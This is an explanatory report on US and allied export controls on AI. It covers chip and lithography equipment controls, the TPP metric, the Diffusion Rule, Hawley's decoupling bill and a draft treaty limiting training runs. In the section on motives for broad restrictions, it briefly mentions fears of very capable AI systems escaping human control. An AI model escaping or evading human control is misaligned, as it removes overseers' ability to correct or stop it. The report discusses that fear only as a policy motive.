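# Restricting AI: whether broad limits on access or narrow controls on components can work, and what isolation costs

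## What can be restricted, by what legal means, and how to judge feasibility

Export controls on artificial intelligence are government rules that limit who may buy, use or learn about the technology. The United States has written most of them, chiefly to slow China's development of AI with military uses. In 2018 it was blocking sales to particular Chinese companies. It has since imposed controls on whole classes of computer chips, the machines that make them and, for 18 days in 2026, two AI models. China has responded with its own controls on materials such as gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets.

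Governments can restrict AI through component controls or access restrictions. A component control restricts one physical input, such as a type of chip. An access restriction is broader and covers rented computing power, trained models, research or people. Some who favour component controls oppose access restrictions, and others would rather keep trade and research open. Much of the disagreement depends on what a government is trying to withhold, because the law treats machines, services, files and people differently, and some are easier to withhold than others.

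### What an AI system is made from

Chip production starts with machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon (lithography), lay down thin films of material (deposition) and cut them away (etching). These machines are large, expensive physical objects that need spare parts and servicing for as long as they run. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

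The chips AI relies on are also physical objects, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Some experts consider HBM a key chokepoint for AI chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company.

The owner of a data centre can rent out its computing power, or compute, as a service to customers who never touch the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could lawfully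 rent the same chip in a third country, until a rule of November 2026 narrowed the gap.

Software and methods are information, and some of this information has a seller. Chip designers depend on electronic design automation, specialised programs from a few companies such as Cadence and Synopsys, which can refuse to provide updates or the software keys that unlock the programs. Research papers and open-source code have no such seller, and their authors post them for anyone to read.

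A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take those copies back.

Model outputs, the answers a user gets back, are harder to classify because the user receives information through a service but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. The government would probably reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

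Skilled people have careers and some freedom to move, and they carry unwritten know-how. Export law applies to them only when they handle particular controlled technology. It does not cover general skill in machine learning, so a government that wants to restrict that skill has to use visas, hiring rules or limits on collaboration.

### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS's rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which centre on the Commerce Control List.

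Each entry on the list has a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. The 3 stands for electronics, and the letter gives the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for machines that make or test them, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item. There is no letter for services, which partly explains why rented compute went unrestricted for so long. Model weights briefly had an entry, 4E091, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced it, and deleted it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

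If the list requires a licence for the destination, the exporter must apply for one. BIS then reviews the application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review, or a presumption of denial. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Under the October 2023 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), exports of advanced chips to that group faced a presumption of denial, while exports to most other destinations on the list faced a presumption of approval. The location of the buyer's parent company also matters, so a Chinese company's Singapore office is treated like a buyer in China.

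BIS can change these policies substantially without changing the list. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shifted certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. One condition, as printed in the Federal Register, is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. Under one licence exception, dating from 2023, the seller of certain less powerful data-centre chips, or of powerful consumer chips, notifies BIS and waits 25 days for an objection.

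BIS often issues AI rules as "interim final rules", which take effect at once or within weeks, and the public comments afterwards. When companies complained about this in 2022, BIS replied that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

**Goods made abroad.** Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips and memory, so controlling only goods shipped from the United States would achieve little. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign companies make with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the rule to Huawei, so that any factory in the world using American tools to make chips for the company came under US export controls. In December 2024 BIS added versions of the rule that cover chipmaking equipment, along with its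 first controls on high-bandwidth memory (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The rule works only while foreign factories depend on American tools, and each use of it gives someone a reason to replace them.

**Named buyers and forbidden uses.** Other controls apply to particular customers. The Entity List names companies and institutions that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them, even with many items that others can buy without one. But corporate structures are easier to change than chip factories. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies, which would have narrowed such gaps, but it suspended that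 rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as Washington and Beijing eased their trade dispute (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

End-use controls require an exporter to get a licence if it knows that an item will go into a forbidden activity, such as making advanced chips in China. The Congressional Research Service notes that this "knowledge" standard limits a firm's responsibility for where its goods end up.

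**People.** A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A chip company may therefore need a licence before it shows a process recipe to one of its own foreign engineers. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people cannot readily read. The October 2022 rule also restricts what "US persons" may do to support advanced chipmaking in China, wherever they work.

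**Letters to single companies.** BIS can also tell a single company, in a confidential "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a given item or customer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce fairly regularly sends such letters to US sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, and often follows them with a public rule. BIS can issue and withdraw these letters quickly. In May 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. The June 2026 letter to the AI company Anthropic was far broader than earlier ones because it applied to every foreign person in the world.

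### Measuring a chip

Rules on chips need a number that separates the ones a company may sell freely from the rest. The October 2022 rule looked partly at how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the altered versions, the A800 and H800, in China. A year later BIS switched to total processing performance (TPP):

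TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, is the basic step in a neural network's arithmetic, and MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of these that a chip can do per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 reflects the industry convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations in data sheets. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip is working with.

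Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Its data sheet lists about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which already includes the factor of 2, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a coarser number format.

The main licensing threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. Lower thresholds of 2,400 and 1,600 apply to chips with a high "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without them, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips that each stay under the limit. A data centre's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 applies above 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

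### Six tests of feasibility

A restriction may not hold even if BIS has the legal authority to impose it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard argument for concentrating on compute, which is that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in a way that data, algorithms and trained models are not. Because those properties describe only the item itself, a fuller assessment needs six questions that also cover the market around it, other governments, and the policy's drawbacks.

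1. How few suppliers are there? One seller can refuse a customer, whereas among a hundred somebody will probably say yes. Ansari argues that the concentration of chip manufacturing is a closing window. On-chip meters that could verify how buyers use their chips need 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years to spread.
2. Can an inspector see the item and count it? Chips come with a TPP and usually a serial number. A large data centre draws power that a utility can meter and gives off heat that an infrared camera can pick up, although power use alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.
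3. Can the controlling government exclude the people it wants to exclude, and keep them out after the sale? Export rules take for granted that somebody can check the end use and spot diversion, the movement of goods to a forbidden buyer after a sale that looked lawful. Ansari's objection is that the controls themselves supply no means of doing either.
4. How long does a substitute take? A worse product counts if the buyer can make up the difference with money, electricity or a larger number of chips.
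5. Do other supplier countries go along? A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning to BIS that foreign products, Chinese ones included, would fill the space that American firms left. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone.
6. What does the control cost the country that imposes it? Lost sales are the easiest part to count. Companies also told BIS that the 2022 rule was so complicated that small firms would block lawful exports out of caution, a charge that BIS disputed while simplifying the text. Damage to research belongs here as well. The 2018 Act itself treats American leadership in science and technology as a matter of national security, so a control that weakens it fails partly on the law's own terms.

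These do not add up to a score, since one bad failure can be enough to sink a control.

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest features on a chip, meets nearly all of these criteria. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells it commercially. The machine is about the size of a bus and depends on ASML's engineers for installation and upkeep, so it is hard to smuggle and harder to run in secret. ASML and its partners took roughly two decades to go from early research to volume production. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Most of the lost revenue is Dutch, so the control costs the United States little. This imbalance may partly explain why cooperation is weaker on less advanced equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, complains that the Netherlands and Japan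 have not fully matched US controls on advanced Chinese factories, which still obtain allied tools, components and servicing.

The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, is a published algorithm that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. Every reader of the paper is a potential supplier. Nobody can count or recall the copies, and nobody needs a substitute because the original is free. Agreement among allies would not change this. US law does not try to restrict the algorithm, because the regulations exempt published information. A government could try to prevent the next such paper, but it would have to stop its own researchers from publishing, and they also learn from one another's papers. An unpublished method is easier to restrict. A company can keep a training technique secret for a time, and deemed-export rules may cover it, but any employee who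 understands the technique can leave and take that knowledge with them.

Most of the other inputs fall between the lithography machine and the paper. Chips, like the lithography machine, have few makers, but there are millions of them spread among many holders, and several fit in a suitcase. Weights have a single holder while they are only on a developer's servers, but that can change overnight if somebody publishes or steals them, and they are then about as hard to restrict as the paper.

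### The rules in order, 2018 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service lists the main steps on chips from 2020 to September 2025. BIS notices and law firms' alerts record most of the later ones.

- November 2018: BIS asked the public which "emerging technologies" it should control, with AI among the candidates.
- May 2020: BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei.
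- October 2022: BIS required licences for advanced AI chips, and for equipment to make advanced chips, going to China.
- January 2023: BIS added Macau.
- October 2023: BIS introduced TPP, caught Nvidia's A800 and H800, and extended chip licensing to many more countries.
- April 2024: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected the 2023 rule and added a licence exception for chip sales that need no advance notice.
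- October 2024: BIS opened its scheme for pre-approved buyers to data centres abroad.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights.
- April 2025: BIS required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to fit the 2023 limits.
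- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of the H20 and of AMD's MI308, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- September 2025: BIS extended controls to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the rule in November.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to China in return for a payment to the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records.
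- January 2026: BIS moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence for advanced chips even at sites outside China, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.
- 12 June 2026: Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models, as reported in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
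- 30 June 2026: Commerce withdrew that order, after the models had spent 18 days offline by the count in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).
- July 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced computing items.
- November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brought large-scale renting of chips to Chinese companies under licence, added licence requirements for five more countries and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

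## The case for controlling a few hardware components

In February 2020, more than two years before the United States controlled AI chips as a class, Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* ranked the things BIS might restrict. Flynn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, put chipmaking equipment first, calling it "likely a highly effective point of export control". Flynn expected controls on general AI software to fail and do harm, thought existing law already covered military software, and warned that chip controls would backfire unless equipment controls came first. Supporters of component controls still use most of this reasoning, though they have changed the order.

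### Flynn's ranking

Flynn used "general-purpose software" to mean libraries such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, which programmers use to build and train their own systems. Flynn compared a library to a machine shop, where people can make specialised tools but which does no particular job by itself. The libraries relied on methods that researchers had already published, some of them decades earlier.

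Flynn's prediction that controls on this software would fail depends on nobody having a reason to guard it. Google and Facebook wanted people to copy their libraries, because outside programmers improved them for free and new employees arrived already knowing them. Even companies that sell expensive software, and so try to stop piracy, often fail. A control would also have hurt American research, since developers share this code over the internet with one another as well as with foreigners. The cost of compliance would have fallen hardest on start-ups. Deemed-export rules could have shut foreign researchers out of projects at a time when immigrants made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers.

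The owner of software for a single application, such as surveillance, makes money by selling it and so protects it. Flynn favoured controlling the dangerous kinds but saw little need for new rules, because the Commerce Control List already covered software specially designed for controlled goods and the munitions list covered military data.

Chipmaking equipment was the best candidate for control because few companies make it and all of them are in allied countries. Citing a 2016 US government report, Flynn put the United States' share of the market at 47%, Japan's at 30%, the Netherlands' at 17%, and South Korea's and Germany's at less than 3% each. ASML was selling a few dozen of its most advanced lithography machines a year at $116 million each and could not keep up with orders. A country that cannot buy, copy or steal such machines must keep importing its advanced chips, and the exporters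 can attach conditions.

For that reason, Flynn wanted American firms to keep selling chips to China, except to particular buyers and for particular uses. A general ban would give Chinese chipmakers the customers that American firms lost. If those chipmakers could still import equipment, they could learn to serve these customers, a process called import substitution, and the exporters would lose their influence.

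Flynn expected a chip ban to prompt import substitution but did not expect the same of an equipment ban, noting that existing equipment controls had not done so. This is the weakest step in the argument, because under those controls the United States usually licensed machines for making chips a generation or two behind the best. Chinese factories could buy good equipment abroad and had little reason to pay for a worse domestic version. A strict ban gives them that reason, and it works only while the machines remain too difficult to build.

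### The TaihuLight supercomputer

Flynn's main evidence about chips is the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. In Flynn's account, US export controls stopped Intel from shipping Xeon processors for it, China used its own SW26010 processors instead, and in less than a year and a half the machine was the fastest in the world. Chinese processor makers gained technical experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned. Flynn could not establish who manufactured the processors, but one source named SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker. If SMIC did make them, American equipment helped China get around the ban on chips, because SMIC had imported much of its equipment from the United States.

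TOP500 (2016), which ranks supercomputers, recorded TaihuLight at 93 petaflops, or 93 quadrillion calculations per second, on its standard test. That put it ahead of Tianhe-2, an older Chinese machine with Intel processors.

But China had wanted the blocked chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, not for TaihuLight, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra told the supercomputing conference SC16 (2016). TaihuLight's processors also came from a line older than the ban. insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) dates the first ShenWei processor to 2006 at the latest and counts TaihuLight's SW26010 as the fourth generation. The same research centre had built a supercomputer called BlueLight around a 16-core ShenWei chip in 2011, according to TOP500's *China tops supercomputer rankings with new 93 petaflop machine*. The Commerce Department blocked the Intel exports in 2015, about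 a year before TaihuLight topped the ranking, which would have been very little time to design a 260-core processor from scratch and build a supercomputer with it.

The history still gives Flynn some support. Dongarra said that China invested heavily in its own designs after the ban, and the Tianhe-2 upgrade was going to replace Intel's chips with a Chinese accelerator. So the ban probably sped up an effort already under way. It is less clear how far this applies to AI chips. A state supercomputing centre can accept an expensive processor made in small numbers, but an AI industry needs chips by the million and has to pay for the electricity to run them.

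### How few companies make the parts

Flynn's market shares cover all chipmaking equipment, but some individual steps are far more concentrated. ASML, for example, has a monopoly on EUV machines. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced contract chipmaking at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. These figures cover what the industry labels 10 nanometres and below, excluding firms that make chips only for themselves. They put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%.

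Three companies supply high-bandwidth memory. The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A quarter earlier the split was 58%, 21% and 21%. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in sales to $7.6 billion. The lead can evidently change within months, but two of the suppliers are South Korean and the third is American, so those two governments could cut off most of the supply.

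But those governments have to agree. On Flynn's figures, the United States has less than half of the equipment market, and the dispute over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, shows the limits of allied support. The bill would cover immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type of lithography that uses longer wavelengths than EUV, and support for machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the ASML sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over those sales unacceptable between partners. The Dutch already keep EUV machines out of China, but they object to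 Washington deciding about the older DUV machines, which bring in a lot of money.

### Compute as the input easiest to govern

Sastry and colleagues moved the argument from the machines to the chips. They look beyond export control to ask how any government, or group of governments, could use compute to oversee AI, but they do not endorse every use they describe.

The case for controlling a few hardware components rests on the importance of compute. The amount of compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Developers paid for it because larger training runs reliably produced better models. Researchers describe this relationship with "scaling laws", equations that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and training compute increase.

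Sastry and colleagues then compare compute with the other inputs to AI, and with the trained model that comes out:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

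A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because it draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Access to chips can also be restricted, since whoever holds a chip can cut off an unwanted user, and two users cannot use the same computing capacity at the same time. Sastry and colleagues give algorithms a low score for how easily access can be restricted, citing the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method. Talent is the hardest input to quantify because there is no good unit for a researcher's ability.

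Controls on these chips can also be narrow. By the same paper's estimate, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could restrict them and leave almost every other buyer of electronics unaffected.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that policy centres on compute because export agencies already know how to set thresholds, license shipments and inspect facilities, and because scaling laws gave them one simple number to regulate. This plausibly explains why officials like compute, but it does not show that compute is unimportant. The stronger objection is that a compute threshold can miss dangerous systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. A chip control aimed at the largest models would do little to stop a specialised system of that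 size.

### How today's supporters depart from Flynn

Flynn wanted strict equipment controls first, with chip sales continuing in the meantime. The October 2022 rule restricted chips and equipment at the same time, and Chinese factories could still buy many of ASML's older machines. By Flynn's reasoning, this combination is risky because it creates demand for Chinese chips while leaving Chinese factories some of the means to make them.

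The change of order also reflects a change of aim. Flynn wanted China to depend on foreign chips so that the countries selling them could influence how China used AI. Supporters of today's chip controls mostly want China to have fewer chips. The two aims conflict, because countries that have already cut off China's supply have little left to threaten it with. Sastry and colleagues report the worry that the United States acted too soon and should have kept China reliant on its supply chain. That worry grew in 2023, when a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip appeared in Huawei's phones. The usual reply is that China was already working towards independence before October 2022, with the ShenWei processors as an early example.

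Controlling chips also takes more policing than controlling lithography machines. Besides diversion, Ansari counts renting and the pooling of weaker chips among the things that the rules give no means of preventing. Some supporters would therefore follow chips after the sale. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a security processor on each AI chip that could prove how its owner had used it. An international body would keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and station staff at the plants that make the security hardware. It would also take a random sample of finished devices for extensive testing. If it tested one device in a thousand and an attacker had slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, its chance of picking at least one of them would be

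1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The system could probably leave out consumer graphics chips, but it would still need far more inspection than Flynn's plan, which depended on a handful of companies declining to ship very large machines.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how US policy has also moved beyond hardware, first to model weights and then to whole models. Flynn had accepted controls on trained systems only where those systems had a sensitive use.

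### What must hold for a narrow control to work

Flynn made this argument just before large language models became important. These models have strengthened the case for controlling hardware, because the leading ones need so much of it, but have weakened the case that everything else can safely stay open.

Flynn's confidence about software rested on the belief that each trained system "can only serve a single, narrow purpose" and needs an enormous set of human-labelled examples. If so, sharing a library gives a rival very little, because the rival still has to collect the data and train a separate system for every task. But a large language model learns mostly from ordinary text, and the same model can write software, translate documents and analyse intelligence reports. Publishing its weights therefore gives away a finished tool. The older rules on "specially designed" software do not fit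 such a model well, since nobody designed it specially for a weapon or a surveillance system.

Flynn also believed that companies want general-purpose AI software to spread, and cited the outcry when OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 as a sign of how strongly researchers would resist secrecy. Companies still publish their software libraries, but the leading American developers now normally keep the weights of their best models private and charge for access. Flynn's point about incentives therefore suggests that these closed models are easier to control than the software Flynn had in mind, because their owners want to protect them, but it doesn't help with controlling open-weight models.

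The largest remaining question is whether published research can make up for missing chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, training an equally good model in the same time two years later would take about 1,100 of the same chips at the slow rate and three at the fast one. A country under chip controls also benefits from these methods if they are public.

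Sastry and colleagues answer that better methods help everyone, so the country with more chips can use those methods to build an even better model. This supports controls meant to keep a country ahead, but not controls meant to deny a rival a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling. The answer also assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models, and that smuggling and rented chips do not close the hardware gap.

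Controlling chips can still restrict who runs a model after it is trained, but it mainly affects large users. Serving a popular model to the public takes thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen, few enough for a military laboratory to obtain under almost any export controls.

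## The case for restricting access to AI broadly

A country that cannot buy enough chips can still rent them abroad, steal a finished model, copy published methods or hire people who know the unpublished ones. Supporters of broad restrictions argue that if an ability is dangerous or decisive enough to justify chip controls, it also justifies closing these other routes. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that AI improves through compute, data and algorithms, so progress can continue through data and algorithms if a government restricts only compute. A thief who steals a finished model also avoids most of the effect of chip controls, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

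### Three motives

Supporters want broad restrictions for different reasons, which affect how much leakage they can accept.

Some supporters of broad restrictions want to keep their own country ahead in AI. They can accept leaks as long as the rival country stays behind, but a restriction that slows their own country's researchers works against that goal.

Others want to keep hostile governments and terrorists from getting particular kinds of help from AI, such as help with making a biological weapon. Even a single leak may defeat that aim, and a poorly guarded data centre in a friendly country is also a danger.

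A third group wants to slow AI everywhere because its members fear that people will lose control of very capable systems. They would restrict their own country too, since an American system that escapes control would be as bad as a Chinese one. Export controls cannot do this because they don't limit AI development in the exporting country.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined the first two motives. BIS issued it a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then treated three groups of countries differently:

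- Eighteen allies, among them Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could go on buying without a licence if the buyer signed a certificate about how it would use the chips.
- China and the other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau, stayed under the existing presumption of denial.
- Everyone else got a quota. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this group at about 120 countries.

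The quota was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double it for a government that promised to protect the chips. Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would refuse further licences. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 50,000 H100s would take only about two months to perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for an advanced model.

Small buyers could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large buyers could apply to become "validated end users" if they met security requirements. Each approved company had its own allowance per country, rising from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count against the host country's quota, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. BIS picked the figures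 to keep approved companies about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the largest clusters.

Companies from the allied group could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

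The rule restricted rented compute indirectly. Allied buyers had to certify that they would not rent out enough compute for customers from outside the allied group to train a controlled model. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a warning to American cloud companies that training such a model for a foreign customer carried a substantial risk of helping to export its weights illegally.

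The control on weights required developers to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the recipient came from the allied group. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips under US jurisdiction. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability because it had no better measure, and said it would consider alternatives.

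BIS deliberately left two large gaps. Foreign customers could still use the most advanced closed models over the internet, a form of access that the order of June 2026 stopped for two Anthropic models. Developers could also publish model weights freely. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, open models did more good than harm.

BIS also designed the threshold to change over time. It exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since there would be little reason to steal it. This was sensible, but it made the American control depend on what foreign developers chose to publish. A Chinese company could have exempted a whole generation of closed American models by releasing a more capable open-weight model.

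BIS said the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, called this "simply incorrect". In its comments to BIS, SIA (2025) objected that the quotas covered many mainstream computing products regardless of how buyers used them, and that BIS had written the rule without accurate data or enough industry expertise. The association's members had sales to lose, but they were right about the scope, because the licence requirement applied to every chip above the usual threshold of 4,800 TPP, including chips for ordinary business computing. The list of allies was also diplomatically awkward, since it included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, with quotas.

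BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies never had to comply with the quotas, so arguments about whether they would have worked rest on their design.

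### Senator Hawley's decoupling bill

Two weeks after BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The bill covered only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but would have restricted research much more than the rule did.

Starting 180 days after becoming law, the bill would have banned Americans from exporting to China any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI, and from importing any such technology or intellectual property developed in China. The bill counted copyrighted works as intellectual property, so the import ban would probably have made it illegal to download a Chinese open-weight model. Wilful violations would have carried the criminal penalties of the 2018 export control law, including up to 20 years in prison.

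A separate part would have barred any American person, company or university from intentionally doing AI research in China or working on it with a Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. Sending information about AI research directly to one of these bodies, or receiving it from one, would also have been an offence. The ban would not have applied to people simply because they were Chinese citizens, so an American professor could still have worked with a Chinese student at an American university, provided the student was not also working for a Chinese institution.

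The bill's definition of AI ended with a catch-all for any system or process that uses computation to "determine outcomes, make or aid decisions" or collect data. Read literally, this covers a payroll spreadsheet. The bill also had no exception for published work, so an American probably could not have safely exchanged even a public paper with a colleague in Beijing.

The research offences carried no prison term, but an organisation would have faced a fine of up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million. Both would have lost their federal grants, contracts and licences, and been barred from federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also have sued for a second fine of up to the same amount and for triple damages. For permanent residents, the bill added the research offences to the immigration law's list of "aggravated felonies", which are grounds for deportation.

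The rules on investment were narrower than the rules on research. Americans could own part of a Chinese AI company or lend to it unless the company helped the military, built surveillance tools or had a part in human rights abuses. An American fund could therefore have invested in a harmless Chinese medical AI company that an American doctor could not have done research with.

The bill attracted no cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows no progress beyond the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

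### Treaties to limit chips and research

The most detailed plan for slowing AI everywhere comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until researchers could do so safely, which might take decades.

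The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold, and training DeepSeek's R1 model had already taken about four times as many operations as the ceiling would allow. People could keep using existing models.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could not break the ban in a reasonable time.

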